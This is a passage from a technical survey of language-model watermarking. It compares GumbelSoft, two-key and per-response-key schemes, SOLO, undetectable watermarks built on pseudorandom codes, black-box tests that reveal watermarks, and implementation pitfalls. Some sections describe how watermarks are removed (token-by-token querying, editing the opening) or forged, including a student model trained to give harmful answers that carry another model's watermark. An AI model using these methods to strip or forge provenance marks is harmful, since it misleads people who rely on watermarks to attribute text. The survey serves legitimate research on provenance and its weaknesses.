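Wu and colleagues' measurements fit this pattern. They measured the BLEU gap between 100 watermarked translations of a text and 100 unwatermarked ones, and chance alone produces a gap of 0.77.

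| β | BLEU gap | Detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.24 | 94.7% |
| 0.1 | 1.03 | 89.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 71.1% |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 40.7% |

(The detection rates come from a separate text generation task.)

### GumbelSoft and the extra draw

GumbelSoft, which Fu and colleagues proposed in 2024, gets a better rate by giving up the guarantee. Gumbel-max sampling picks the token with the largest total of log-probability and keyed noise. GumbelSoft draws a token at random instead, with probability proportional to

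e^(total/τ).

The number τ is a second temperature, separate from the model's own. When τ is close to 0, the sampler nearly always picks the token with the largest total, as in Gumbel-max sampling. A higher τ makes it more likely to pick another token.

Verma and colleagues needed distinct candidates for best-of-n selection and arrived at the same formula with τ = 1. The formula flattens the distribution but keeps the tokens' ranking by probability. For example, if the model gives one token 90% and the only alternative 10%, the likelier token's probability falls to 81.6% on average over keys. Verma and colleagues put the largest distortion with two tokens at roughly 8 percentage points.

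The same calculation for other values of τ shows how variety and distortion rise together:

| τ | Average probability of a 90% token | Agreement on a 50/50 choice after a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Gumbel-max) | 90% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 89% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 79% |
| 1 (Verma and colleagues) | 82% | 67% |

Independent responses would agree on the 50/50 choice half the time, so even in the last row, a third of the possible agreement above that level remains. For the 90% token, setting τ = 1 distorts the probability about as much as raising the model's temperature from 1 to 1.5. The green-list watermark with vLLM's plug-in settings distorts it less, lowering the same token's probability to roughly 85%.

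Detection hardly gets worse. In Fu and colleagues' test, GumbelSoft with τ = 0.5 lowered Self-BLEU to 0.68, the same as skipping 40% of tokens, and the detector still missed only 57% of the answers. They explain that when the sampler doesn't pick the top token, it usually picks another with a high keyed score. The flatter distribution probably also helps, because it adds uncertainty that the watermark can use.

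Verma and colleagues found that choosing the better of two watermarked candidates also did little harm to detection. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the share of watermarked texts that were missed rose from 2.5% to 3.3%. But the false positive rate was high, at 5.9%, so the test provides little evidence about stricter thresholds.

Whether the flattening matters depends on the use. Guo and colleagues found that GumbelSoft with τ = 0.5 left 14% of the possible extra agreement on trivia questions, against 44% for SynthID-Text. Yet a vote among ten answers lost 4.2 percentage points of accuracy with GumbelSoft and 3.7 with SynthID-Text. If dependence were the only problem, GumbelSoft should have lost much less accuracy. The flatter distribution probably makes each answer a little less accurate, and voting cannot fully repair that.

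### Two keys instead of one

TextSeal, a watermark from Meta, switches between two keys. Before each token, the sampler picks the second key with a small probability (10% by default) and otherwise the first, then applies Gumbel-max sampling with the chosen key. Either key gives the right probabilities on average, so the single-token guarantee still holds. With a context history added within each response, the single-response guarantee holds too. vLLM offers the method as an option.

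Sander and colleagues write that the two keys "restore output diversity". This is compatible with Guo and colleagues' proof that the method leaves at least half of the dependence at a collision, because output diversity and dependence at a collision are different properties.

Sander and colleagues generated two answers to each of 1,000 requests for an explanation, allowed up to 2,048 tokens per answer, and measured how much the wording overlapped. At any given step, two responses use the same key with probability

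0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

The chance that two responses match for 20 steps in a row is only about 2%. Long answers therefore have many opportunities to diverge, and once their wording differs, most of their keyed contexts do too. A measure of overlap across the whole text will show a large improvement.

Guo and colleagues asked whether the final answers agree. If both responses write the same label before the answer, they share a context again, and a single choice of key decides whether they use the same numbers. With the default setting, they do 82% of the time. Using both keys equally often lowers this to 50%, the minimum.

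Their experiment with vLLM and Qwen2.5-7B shows how far apart the two measures can be. The questions are trivia, and the answers come in a JSON form:

| | Ten identical responses | Majority answer correct | AUROC of the vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 0% | 59.3% | 85% |
| One key | 99% | 54.4% | 50% |
| Two keys, second used 10% of the time | 12% | 53.7% | 78% |
| Two keys, used equally | 4% | 56.8% | 82% |

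With the default setting, most of the identical responses disappeared and the vote share became a useful warning signal again, but the majority answer was no more accurate than with one key. The default may well nearly solve the problem for a chatbot user who presses "regenerate" on a long answer, but it doesn't for an application that counts votes, and checking only whether the responses look different would miss this. If responses reach the same context before the answer 90% of the time, ten responses are worth about 1.3 independent ones with the default setting and about 2 with equal use of the keys.

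The detector has no record of which key produced which token, so it computes a score for each key and adds the two, weighted by how often the sampler uses each key. With the default setting, detection needs about 22% more text than with a single key. Using the two keys equally often again halves the dependence and doubles the text needed.

Sander and colleagues offset this loss in detection by giving more weight to tokens with high uncertainty, as estimated by a small auxiliary model. On their test texts, this improved the median p-value from about 10^−4.8 to 10^−6.2. The weighting helped every method of adding variety that they tried, so it isn't a reason to prefer two keys. They chose two keys over an equally good method that skips tokens because two keys suit speculative decoding, where a small model drafts tokens for a larger one. The drafted tokens can use one key and the corrections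 the other.

### A different key for each response

Giving each response its own key makes the responses fully independent of each other. Guo and colleagues tested a version in which the provider holds ten keys and uses a different one for each of the ten responses in a request. If each response also keeps its own context history, no combination of key and context repeats within the request, so the multi-response guarantee holds for those ten responses.

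The detector doesn't know which key a text used, so it has to try all of them. This raises the risk of a false alarm. If each test flags 1% of unwatermarked texts, the chance that at least one of ten tests does so is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

Each test must use a threshold of about 0.1% to bring the total back to 1%. This raises the threshold from 2.33 to 3.09 standard deviations above the average for unwatermarked text.

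Wu and colleagues ruled out a new key for every response on these grounds, but the cost grows slowly when the number of keys is finite. Suppose a text with one key has an even chance of detection at 100 tokens. By the usual normal approximation, the same chance requires:

| Number of keys | Threshold in standard deviations | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | 100 |
| 10 | 3.09 | 176 |
| 1,000 | 4.26 | about 335 |
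| 1,000,000 | 5.61 | about 580 |

Detection with a million keys requires only about three times as much text as with ten. But for many short answers, going from one key to ten is enough to prevent detection. When Qwen2.5-7B answered school math problems from GSM8K in JSON, Guo and colleagues' detector found 51.6% of its responses with one key and 33.1% with ten.

The provider could also draw a key at random for each response. With sixteen keys, any two responses have a one in sixteen chance of sharing a key. Among ten responses, the chance that at least one pair shares a key is 97%, but the effect on a vote is small. In Guo and colleagues' trivia tests, about 5% of the possible extra agreement remained. Detection on the math problems was 29.1%, lower than with ten separate keys because the detector has more keys to try.

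Fu and colleagues had less success with a related method, shifting the keyed numbers by a random amount for each response. This amounts to choosing among as many keys as there are possible shifts. With shifts of up to 200 places, the answers were about as varied as with GumbelSoft at τ = 0.5, but the detector missed 90% of them.

### Starting at a random place in a long list

Kuditipudi and colleagues take their random numbers from a long secret list, starting at a random point for each response so that the same prompt doesn't produce the same text every time. As long as no two responses use the same entry in the list, the responses are jointly distributed like ordinary draws from the model.

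This method avoids template funnels, which Guo and colleagues described after the 2023 paper. A shared label before the answer does not make responses use the same random number, because the number depends on a token's place in the list and not on the words before it. The probability that two responses use the same entry for their answers is about one divided by the length of the list, or 0.1% for a list of 1,000 entries.

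Some dependence remains when two responses use overlapping stretches of the list. If the list has 100,000 entries and each response is 400 tokens long, any two responses have about a 0.8% chance of overlapping. Most overlaps do little harm because the same number is applied to a different set of probabilities in each text. The responses are identical only if they start at the same entry and have the same prompt.

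This makes detection slower, because the detector has to search the whole list. In the version that tolerates inserted and deleted words, comparing one block of text with one position takes time proportional to the square of the block's length. For a 400-token text, 100,000 entries and blocks of 50 tokens, one score takes on the order of 10¹¹ steps. The published procedure then repeats the calculation with freshly drawn lists to estimate the scores unwatermarked text would get. A p-value of 1% requires at least 99 repetitions.

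A provider could make responses exactly independent by crossing off each entry after use. The guarantee would then cover every response to every user, which no other method described here achieves while watermarking every token. But the list would have to be as long as everything the model ever writes, and the detector would have to search all of it. Kuditipudi and colleagues acknowledge that detection time has to grow with the number of queries.

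### One context history for several responses

The remaining option is to keep one key and share the context history among several responses, as Hu and colleagues proposed for batches and SynthID-Text allows with K above 1. The responses are then exactly independent, and the detector needs to test only one key. But answers to the same question use the same phrases. If ten responses all contain "so the total is", only one of them can carry the watermark on the word that follows. Guo and colleagues found that in a request for ten math answers in JSON, only 53% of the scored tokens carried the watermark. The detector identified 28.6% of the responses, fewer than with ten separate keys.

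How the two methods compare depends on the task. On GSM8K, the history detected clearly fewer responses than separate keys in four of the ten settings. On trivia, where answers share less wording, it detected more in eight of ten.

Dathathri and colleagues set K to 1 for SynthID-Text because a longer history makes the watermark harder to detect, and the 53% figure shows how large the loss in detection can be. They also had little reason to accept that loss, because their quality tests used ratings of single responses, which cannot reveal dependence between responses.

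### SOLO

SOLO, which Guo and colleagues proposed in November 2026, keeps the shared history but changes what counts as a context. Its keyed context consists of the two tokens just before the choice and two earlier tokens, called anchors. One anchor comes from the 3rd to 12th most recent tokens, and the other from the 13th to 32nd. Two responses use the same context only if all four tokens match, which is rarer than sharing a stock phrase.

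For a request with several responses, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with an empty list of used contexts, shared by all the responses.
2. Write the responses in parallel, one token at a time, going through them in a fixed order.
3. For each new token, take the last two tokens of that response. In each of the two earlier stretches, give every token a hash value and take the token with the lowest value as the anchor.
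4. If this combination is not on the list, add it and choose the next token by Gumbel-max sampling with the provider's key.
5. If it is on the list, draw the next token with ordinary randomness.

The detector rebuilds the contexts from the text, without needing the prompt or the other responses, and tests one key. Tokens that the sampler drew with ordinary randomness look unwatermarked.

Choosing anchors by hash makes them less likely to change when the text is edited, because the token with the lowest hash value usually stays the same when the stretch moves by one place. If the anchor were always the token 20 places back, inserting one word would change it for each of the next 20 tokens. In Guo and colleagues' tests, one insertion or deletion removed the watermark from 5.9 tokens on average with SOLO, 4.4 with ordinary four-token contexts, and 27 with anchors at fixed distances. They used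 a public hash, and warn that an attacker who knows it could remove the watermark from up to 33 tokens with one edit. A provider should therefore make the hash depend on the secret key.

### Why SOLO's independence is exact

The pseudorandom function can be thought of as drawing fresh random numbers the first time the sampler calls it on a context and returning the same numbers on any later call. SOLO's sampler adds each context to the list before it writes the next token, so it never calls the function twice on the same context, and the responses are therefore independent.

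Every keyed choice therefore uses fresh numbers that are independent of everything written so far in any of the responses. The single-token guarantee then ensures that the chosen token has exactly the probability the model gives it after the preceding text in its response. The same is true of tokens drawn with ordinary randomness. The probability of any particular set of ten responses is therefore the product of the model's probabilities for all their tokens, as it would be for ten independent draws.

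This argument holds however the algorithm builds its contexts, so it also covers the plain shared history. The anchors only affect how many tokens carry the watermark. The proof does require that the order in which responses claim contexts not depend on the random numbers, which a fixed order guarantees. If the algorithm used the numbers to choose which response gets a context, they would no longer be random for that response.

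### Detection rates on one task

The detection rates below are for Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K answers in JSON, at a 1% false positive rate. The extra agreement is averaged over five models on trivia questions. A score of 0% means the answers are independent, and 100% means they always match.

| Method | Guarantee | Extra agreement | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed key | one response | 85% | 51.6% |
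| GumbelSoft, τ = 0.5 | none | 14% | 53.5% |
| SynthID-Text | one response | 44% | 42.1% |
| Random choice of 16 keys | one response | 5% | 29.1% |
| Ten separate keys | ten responses in a request | 0% | 33.1% |
| Shared history, four-token contexts | all responses in a request | 0% | 28.6% |
| SOLO | all responses in a request | 0% | 37.1% |

SOLO raised the share of watermarked tokens from 53% to 68% on this task and detected the most responses of the three exact methods. Across all 26 combinations of model, task and format, it detected significantly more responses than separate keys did in 21 and significantly more than the plain history did in 20. With four responses per request instead of ten, fewer contexts clash, and SOLO's detection rate on this task rose to 44.8%. But a provider using separate keys would then need only four keys, which would make detection easier for that method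 too.

SOLO's lead on this task may be partly inflated, because Guo and colleagues used the same problems and model to confirm their choice of two anchors. A plain history with eight-token contexts also detected 39.9% of unedited responses, slightly more than SOLO, but with 10% random insertions and deletions it detected only 11.7%, compared with 17.6% for SOLO.

Random substitutions removed most of SOLO's advantage. On unedited text, SOLO significantly beat the best acceptable alternative in 17 of the 26 combinations. After substitutions in 10% of the tokens, it did so in only one combination and was significantly worse in two. A provider who expects people to edit the text has less reason to choose SOLO over the simpler methods.

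SOLO's detection rate on this task is 14.5 percentage points lower than that of a fixed Gumbel-max key. The gap is smaller against SynthID-Text, which Gemini uses, and SOLO detected more responses than SynthID-Text in 10 of the 26 combinations. Guo and colleagues scored SynthID-Text with a simple average, which is weaker than the best detectors for it, so SynthID-Text's true lead is probably somewhat wider.

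### What happens between requests

SOLO's guarantee covers only one request, because the list starts empty again at the next request and the key stays the same. Ten responses generated in a single request are independent, but if a developer sends the same prompt in ten separate requests, short answers come out identical, as they do with an ordinary fixed key. Two people who ask the same question also get the same short answer.

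The plain history has the same limit if the provider clears it after each request, and separate keys have it if the provider always gives the first response to a request the first key. Random keys and random starting points don't depend on where a request begins or ends. With a pool of 1,000 keys, any two responses have a 0.1% chance of sharing a key, whoever asked for them, but the detector needs more than three times as much text as with one key.

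## Undetectable watermarks and what repeated queries reveal

With the practical remedies, independence lasts only until a request ends, the provider clears its list, or two responses happen to share a key, depending on the remedy. Cryptographers have sought a guarantee without such a limit. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) calls a watermark undetectable if nobody without the key can tell the watermarked model from the original, even after many queries of their own choosing.

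### The definition

The definition describes a game in which an observer, which can be any computer program, sends prompts to two black boxes. The first box always contains the original model, and the second contains either the same model or the watermarked version, under a secret key that stays the same for the whole game. The observer may choose each prompt after reading the earlier responses, and then guesses what the second box contains. The watermark is undetectable if no efficient observer does noticeably better than chance. "Efficient" means that the running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the key, and "noticeably" excludes any advantage that shrinks faster than every inverse polynomial as the key gets longer.

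The weaker guarantees average over keys, but an observer who asks the same question several times sees the effects of only one key. A guarantee that keeps the key fixed across queries covers this case.

The definition also covers uses that nobody has tested. An application that samples ten responses and takes a vote is an efficient program. If the watermark noticeably changed the application's accuracy or vote shares, the observer could run it on both boxes and win the game. The same argument applies to best-of-n selection, semantic entropy and anything else a computer can calculate in reasonable time.

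Some papers describe a weaker guarantee in similar terms. In *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models*, Bahri and Wieting (2024) present a method that customers can use to watermark the output of somebody else's model, by drawing several candidate passages and choosing among them with a keyed score. They describe the result as indistinguishable from ordinary sampling, but their theorem covers only one response at a time. It also assumes that the keyed numbers are independent, and they acknowledge that some texts blatantly violate this assumption.

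The restriction to efficient observers is unavoidable. Christ and colleagues proved that an observer with unlimited computing power could expose any useful watermark by collecting a moderate number of responses and running the detector with every possible key. With a 128-bit key, a computer testing a billion billion keys per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

### Collecting randomness before using the key

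Their construction postpones the watermark until the response has become unique. It works on bits, so it gives every token a binary code, about 17 bits long for GPT-4's vocabulary of 100,277 tokens. It also tracks how much randomness the response has used so far. A choice with probability p adds log₂(1/p) bits to this total. For example, choosing "gray" at 50% adds 1 bit, "windy" at 20% adds 2.3 bits, and "Berlin" at 99.9% adds 0.0014 bits.

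The sampler then works as follows:

1. Write the beginning of the response with ordinary randomness and add up the bits of randomness used.
2. When the total reaches a threshold, say 64 bits, save everything written so far as the seed.
3. For each later bit of text, compute a number between 0 and 1 from the key, the seed and the position of the bit.
4. Write a 1 if the number is no larger than the model's probability of a 1, and otherwise write a 0.

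Step 4 is inverse transform sampling with two outcomes, so each bit has the right probability. Every position in the response has its own number, so the scheme needs no context history to prevent loops.

Two responses share keyed numbers only if their openings are identical. Since an opening contains at least 64 bits of randomness, the model writes any particular one with a probability of at most 2⁻⁶⁴. Among a billion responses, the chance that at least two have the same opening is at most about 3%. With a threshold of 128 bits, that chance is below 10⁻²⁰.

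An observer cannot prevent this by dictating the opening in the prompt. Dictated words are nearly certain to appear, so they add almost nothing to the total, and the sampler keeps using ordinary randomness until the response contains enough unpredictable words. Making every response use the same template fails for a similar reason. Ten responses may all have "Final answer:" before the answer, but each response's seed includes its own opening, so the sampler uses different pseudorandom numbers to choose the words of each answer.

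This is consistent with the theorem of Wu, Cui and colleagues that no sampler without a memory can preserve the model's distribution under a fixed key, because the scheme does change the distribution. Under one key, each opening has only one possible continuation, while the original model could continue it in many ways. For a long response, the total variation distance between the two distributions is close to 1. But an observer would have to see the same opening twice to notice the change.

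### What the scheme gives up

The proof of undetectability assumes a secure pseudorandom function but nothing about the text. Detection, however, requires entropy in the text. If a text averages 2 bits of randomness per token, an opening that must contain 64 bits takes 32 tokens, and none of them carries a watermark. A short trivia answer or a name for a cat ends before the opening is complete. Ten such answers are as independent of one another as ordinary ones, but the provider cannot recognise any of them.

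Every undetectable watermark has this limitation. The model writes a given response with 10 bits of randomness about once in a thousand attempts, so an observer can collect enough responses to compare its frequency in the two boxes. Christ and colleagues proved that exposing a watermark on responses with at most t bits takes a number of queries exponential in t. A provider can therefore safely mark only responses with far too much randomness for an observer to make that many queries.

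The detector isn't given the point where the opening ended, so it tries every possible place. The published detection threshold is extremely strict because it rises with the entropy threshold. With an entropy threshold of 64 bits, detection requires a score 64 standard deviations above the average for unwatermarked text. Reaching that score would take about 36,000 tokens at 2 bits of entropy per token. A provider could set the detection threshold separately without affecting undetectability. A threshold of about 4.6 standard deviations would limit false positives to 1% of unwatermarked texts in total, and a response would have an even chance of detection at roughly 190 tokens after the opening.

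The more serious weakness is that small edits can break the watermark. If somebody changes one word in the opening, the detector computes the wrong seed and finds no watermark in the rest of the text. Guo and colleagues note that seeding from a prefix lets one edit change every later keyed context, whereas with a four-token context an edit affects only about five tokens. Inserting a word after the opening also makes detection much harder, because it shifts the position of every later bit. A second version of the scheme starts a new seed whenever the text has accumulated enough fresh randomness. It can recognise an excerpt, but only if the excerpt contains two consecutive unedited blocks.

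Undetectability also means that a user can always remove the watermark. A single token contains too little entropy to mark undetectably, so a user who requests a response one token at a time gets unwatermarked text. Christ and colleagues estimated that generating 8,000 tokens from GPT-4 this way would raise the cost from $0.48 to about $960 at 2023 prices.

### Pseudorandom codes

In *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Christ and Gunn (2024) explain why earlier schemes could not be both robust and undetectable. If a keyed context is ℓ bits long, the watermark survives roughly one error in every ℓ bits, and correlations between responses appear after about 2^(ℓ/2) responses. Lengthening the context makes repeats rarer but also makes the watermark less robust to edits.

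Their solution is the pseudorandom code, a new kind of error-correcting code. An ordinary error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it even if some bits change. A pseudorandom code also hides that redundancy, so its codewords look like random bits to anyone without the decoding key, however many they collect in a feasible time.

For each response, the sampler draws a fresh codeword and uses each of its bits to influence one bit of the text. Suppose the model gives the next bit a 30% chance of being 1. If the codeword bit is 1, the sampler raises the chance to 60%. If it is 0, the sampler lowers the chance to zero. The average is still 30%, and the text bit matches the codeword bit 80% of the time. The two always match when the model gives 0 and 1 equal chances, and match little more than half the time when the model is nearly certain. The finished text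 is a noisy copy of the codeword, which the detector can decode without the prompt.

The secret structure consists of parity checks. Each check is a small set of positions at which the codeword contains an even number of ones. A random string passes half of the checks. A codeword with 10% of its bits flipped passes a check on three positions with probability

½ + ½ × 0.8³ = 75.6%,

and a check on ten positions with probability 55.4%. Smaller checks make detection easier, but they are also easier for an observer to find. A codeword of 1,000 bits has about 166 million possible sets of three positions, which a computer can search, and about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten. Christ and Gunn let the size of the checks grow with the logarithm of the codeword's length, which balances the two.

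The encoder also flips some bits of every codeword at random, because an observer could otherwise find the structure with linear algebra. The security of the code then depends on the hardness of learning parity with noise, a standard problem in cryptography. The proof requires either a strong version of this hardness assumption, or a weaker version together with a less established assumption about hidden parity checks.

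An earlier version of the paper contained two errors. A reviewer pointed out that a published result showed the less established assumption to be false for the paper's parameters. The robustness proof also didn't account for the fact that, in a response with several codewords, the errors in one could depend on the codewords before it. Christ and Gunn fixed the first error by changing the parameters and the second by combining each codeword with a secret random mask, and the main results still held.

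The resulting watermark tolerates random substitutions at any fixed rate below one half if the text is long enough and has enough entropy. It also tolerates random deletions if the text does not repeat words too often. Unlike with a pool of keys, the detector's work does not grow with the variety of responses, because one decoding key works for every codeword.

Later work strengthened these results. Golowich and Moitra (2024) extended the guarantee from random edits to edits an adversary chooses, up to a fixed fraction of the text. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) explains that such codes are necessary as well as sufficient for a robust, undetectable watermark. It also considers attackers who can query the detector, which requires a stronger code. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) addresses low-entropy text, which suits the method least, and defines the codes over general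 vocabularies instead of only bits.

*Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (Wang and Shang, 2025) presents two watermarks. The practical one allows many more possible outputs than a fixed list of random numbers does. The other is theoretical and has a proof of undetectability, but the proof does not extend to the practical version.

The difference between a fixed key and a pseudorandom code is especially clear in image generators. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture. If a fixed key sets the sign of each noise value, all pictures start from the same pattern of signs and vary less than they should. Yossef and colleagues measured a clear loss of variety with two earlier image watermarks. Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024), in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, instead use a fresh pseudorandom codeword to choose the noise for each picture. They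 found no loss of quality, whereas every earlier scheme they tested reduced it, and they could reliably store 512 bits in a picture. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) builds on the same codes. The algorithm in *Reject and Report* (2026) requires an index that never repeats under one key, so a provider who resets the index by mistake would violate its assumptions.

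### What outsiders can detect

SynthID-Text at its usual setting and vLLM's default watermark do not guarantee undetectability, and outsiders can detect watermarks that lack this guarantee. In *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) developed statistical tests for someone who can only prompt a model and read its responses. The tests cover green-list watermarks, watermarks with a fixed list of random numbers, and watermarks with a context history that spans several responses. On Mistral-7B and two Llama 2 models, each test's median result was significant for its own type of watermark and for no other. They estimated the average cost at less than $3 for the green-list test, $0.30 for the fixed-list test and $0.10 for the context-history test.

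All of the tests check for regularities that a reused key leaves behind. For example, a list with 256 starting places allows at most 256 different responses to a prompt. Among 1,000 long responses, only about 251 would be distinct, while an ordinary model would produce 1,000 distinct ones. With 2,048 starting places, about 791 would be distinct.

The result for context histories suggests that repeated requests would also reveal SOLO, because it clears its history after each request. Each request on its own still satisfies the multi-response guarantee.

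Gloaguen and colleagues later found that their green-list test also detected SynthID-Text on the open model Gemma-7B. The test never averages over keys, and under one key SynthID-Text's tournament favours the same tokens whenever the same context appears, as a green list does.

The tests found no evidence of a watermark in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro, or later in the Gemini 1.5 Flash API. The Gemini 1.5 Flash result was consistent with Google's statements at the time about where it used SynthID-Text. These results do not apply to the watermarks that Google and Anthropic use now.

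Simple attempts to hide a watermark did not work well. The tests still detected nearly all watermarks when the provider watermarked only every second response, and they detected green-list watermarks that switched randomly among three keys. Using ordinary randomness for 5% of tokens hid a list of 2,048 entries from a test with 1,000 responses, but it did not hide a list of 256.

Gloaguen and colleagues tried a more promising approach, using the entropy rule from Christ and colleagues. They modified Gumbel-max sampling to apply the watermark only if the last few tokens contained enough randomness. As they raised the amount of randomness required, their own test lost power faster than the provider's detector did. They call the modified scheme a proof of concept, and it has no guarantee of undetectability.

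The same rule could help with template funnels, though their experiments did not cover this. The words of a fixed label are almost certain, so the sampler would switch to ordinary randomness just before the answer. If the rule required 8 bits of randomness in the context, two responses would share a watermarked context at the answer with probability at most 1/256. Ten responses would then be worth about 9.7 independent ones. However, detection would be weaker because more tokens would carry no watermark.

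A provider may not need undetectability. Google and Anthropic have announced their watermarks, so a test that reveals one gives away no secret. Christ and Gunn accept that some noticeable changes may be harmless if the quality stays high, but they argue that nobody can measure quality in every application, while undetectability protects it in all of them.

### What another model can learn

A language model can learn the regularities that a reused key leaves in watermarked text. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) generated 640,000 watermarked passages with Llama 2 7B and trained a second copy of the model on them. This student model had no access to the key and generated text by ordinary random sampling. The researchers then measured how well the original detector could tell the student's text from human text. If the student had learned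 nothing about the watermark, the detector's AUROC would be 50%.

| Watermark in the training text | AUROC for the student's text |
|---|---|
| Gumbel-max, two-token context | 98% |
| Gumbel-max, three-token context | 88% |
| Gumbel-max, four-token context | 65% |
| List of 256 entries, one starting place | 100% |
| List of 256 entries, 256 starting places | 97% |

The student could learn these watermarks because the passages were not independent. In a large set of independent passages, the words that follow "today is" appear about as often as the model's probabilities predict. With a reused key, the keyed numbers favour the same words after "today is" in every passage, so the deviations add up instead of cancelling out, and the student learns them like any other pattern in the text. With the list, about 2,500 passages shared each of the 256 starting places.

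A student may also copy individual word choices that it saw only once, so a faint trace of the watermark would not by itself prove dependence. Weak learning does not prove independence either. Four-token contexts seldom repeat in varied prose, which explains the low score in the table, but they still produce identical short answers when people repeat a prompt. Gu and colleagues found that longer training strengthened the learned watermarks, with no sign of levelling off.

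A model that learns a watermark can also be used to forge it. In another experiment, Gu and colleagues trained a less cautious model on text from a chat model with a green-list watermark. On a benchmark of harmful questions, the chat model gave no harmful answers, while the newly trained model answered 71% of the questions, and its harmful answers typically carried the chat model's watermark. They conclude that a watermark should not serve as proof that a particular model wrote a text.

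With the scheme of Christ and colleagues, a student model could copy a watermarked passage word for word but could not learn to watermark new ones. That would require predicting the keyed numbers for an opening it had never seen, which a secure pseudorandom function makes infeasible.

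## Implementation choices that break the assumptions of the proofs

The proofs for distortion-free watermarks assume an idealised sampler that starts from the final next-token distribution, draws once per token, and takes its numbers from a perfect random function. The software companies use to run models departs from these assumptions in several places. Researchers have measured errors from a few of these departures, but the others are only possible sources of error, with no published figures from a deployed system.

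### Settings that change the probabilities

Dathathri and colleagues define the model's distribution as the distribution after temperature and truncation, and they apply SynthID-Text after those steps. Google's *SynthID* documentation gives the same order for the version released to developers. The guarantee that the watermark is distortion-free is therefore relative to the temperature and truncation settings. If a provider raised its default temperature to make the watermark easier to detect, its text would change, but the watermark would still count as distortion-free.

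A developer who applied the watermark before truncation would lose the guarantee. In the weather example, the model gives "gray" a probability of 50%, "overcast" 30% and "windy" 20%. If top_k is 2, truncating first removes "windy" and leaves "gray" at 62.5% and "overcast" at 37.5%. If one tournament round comes first, three of the eight possible sets of scores move "windy" into the top two. Averaged over keys, the final probabilities are then 54.4% for "gray", 31.1% for "overcast" and 14.5% for "windy". With Gumbel-max sampling, truncating afterwards would have no effect, because the rule has already picked a single token.

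Other settings also change the probabilities. In version 0.20, vLLM's ordinary sampler removes forbidden tokens, then applies the developer's adjustments to individual tokens and penalties for repetition, and then draws a token. A watermark that replaces only the draw preserves the adjusted distribution. Repetition penalties don't break this guarantee, because the proof for a whole response allows the probabilities at each step to depend on all the earlier text.

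When a developer requires JSON or a fixed set of answers, the software similarly removes every token that would break the format and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Suppose a model would begin its answer with "Probably" 60% of the time, "No" 30% and "Yes" 10%, and the format allows only "Yes" or "No". Rescaling gives "No" 75%, even if most answers that begin with "Probably" would have continued with "yes". A watermark applied after this step reproduces the 75% exactly, but its guarantee does not cover the change the format made to the answers.

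A strict format also makes detection harder, because the tokens it determines carry no evidence of the watermark. If the format determines 40% of the tokens, detection needs about 2.8 times as much text as it would if every token were as free to vary as the other 60%.

Some settings may stop working as a developer expects. For example, vLLM accepts a random seed with each request, so a developer might send ten seeds to get ten different answers. With Gumbel-max sampling under one key, changing the seed should make no difference until a context repeats.

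Anthropic warns that text from six older models (Claude Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5) may not reliably carry the watermark when a developer changes temperature, top_p or top_k from its default. It doesn't say why. A lower temperature or tighter truncation would weaken any watermark of this kind, but Anthropic's software might also switch the watermark off when these settings change. Either cause would make detection less reliable, but the warning is not evidence of distortion.

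### Rounded and reused random numbers

Computers store random numbers with limited precision. Suppose a sampler uses inverse transform sampling with 8-bit numbers, so the only possible values are 0/256, 1/256 and so on up to 255/256, spaced about 0.0039 apart. A token with a probability of 0.001 gets an interval of length 0.001. If that interval runs from 0.900 to 0.901, it contains none of the possible values, and the sampler can never choose the token. If it runs from 0.902 to 0.903, it contains 231/256, and the token's probability becomes about 0.0039, nearly four times too high.

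Averaging over keys does not remove this error if the tokens stay in the same order, because every key draws from the same 256 values. If the order changes with the key, the errors average out. A token with probability 0.001 then has an interval that contains one of the values in about a quarter of its possible positions. In those positions it is chosen with probability 0.0039, so its average probability is 0.001.

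Real samplers use much finer numbers. In the common 32-bit format, the largest number below 1 is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ away from it. With Gumbel-max sampling, a token with a probability of 10⁻⁸ would almost never be chosen, because its random number would have to be even closer to 1. Even if nearly all of a 250,000-token vocabulary consisted of such tokens, their combined probability would be at most 0.25%, and truncation would normally remove them.

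vLLM offers 64-bit noise for its ordinary sampler but leaves it off by default. The option also had a bug, which the project fixed in June 2026. As tianyu-z (2026) explained in *[BUG] Fix FP64 Gumbel precision coverage*, some ways of drawing tokens kept using 32-bit noise after a developer had switched the option on. This was a failure in ordinary sampling, not in the watermark. A watermark could fail in the same way, since the software has to apply it separately in each of these places.

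SynthID-Text's scores are usually 0 or 1, so fine precision matters less. Google's software looks the scores up in a table, and Google recommends at least 2¹⁶ (65,536) entries to keep them unbiased. If the entries are random zeros and ones, the share of ones typically differs from 50% by about 0.2 percentage points in a table of that size and by about 3 points in a table of 256 entries.

This imbalance alone would not distort the text. If every token has the same 53% chance of scoring 1, none has an advantage, and the terms in the tournament formula still cancel. But the imbalance would make detection less accurate. Thirty rounds give a 200-token text 6,000 scores, whose average has a standard deviation of about 0.65 percentage points. A 3-point shift is more than four times as large, so a detector calibrated for an average of 50% would flag nearly every human text. Google supplies a detector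 trained on both watermarked and unwatermarked text, which should correct for most of the shift.

The scores must also be independent between rounds. Google tells developers to supply a list of different random integers, one per round. If two rounds used the same integer, they would presumably give every token the same score twice. Two rounds with identical scores are equivalent to one match with four competitors, which has the same kind of bias as a match with three. A token with a probability of 90% and a single rival would then fall to 86.4% on average.

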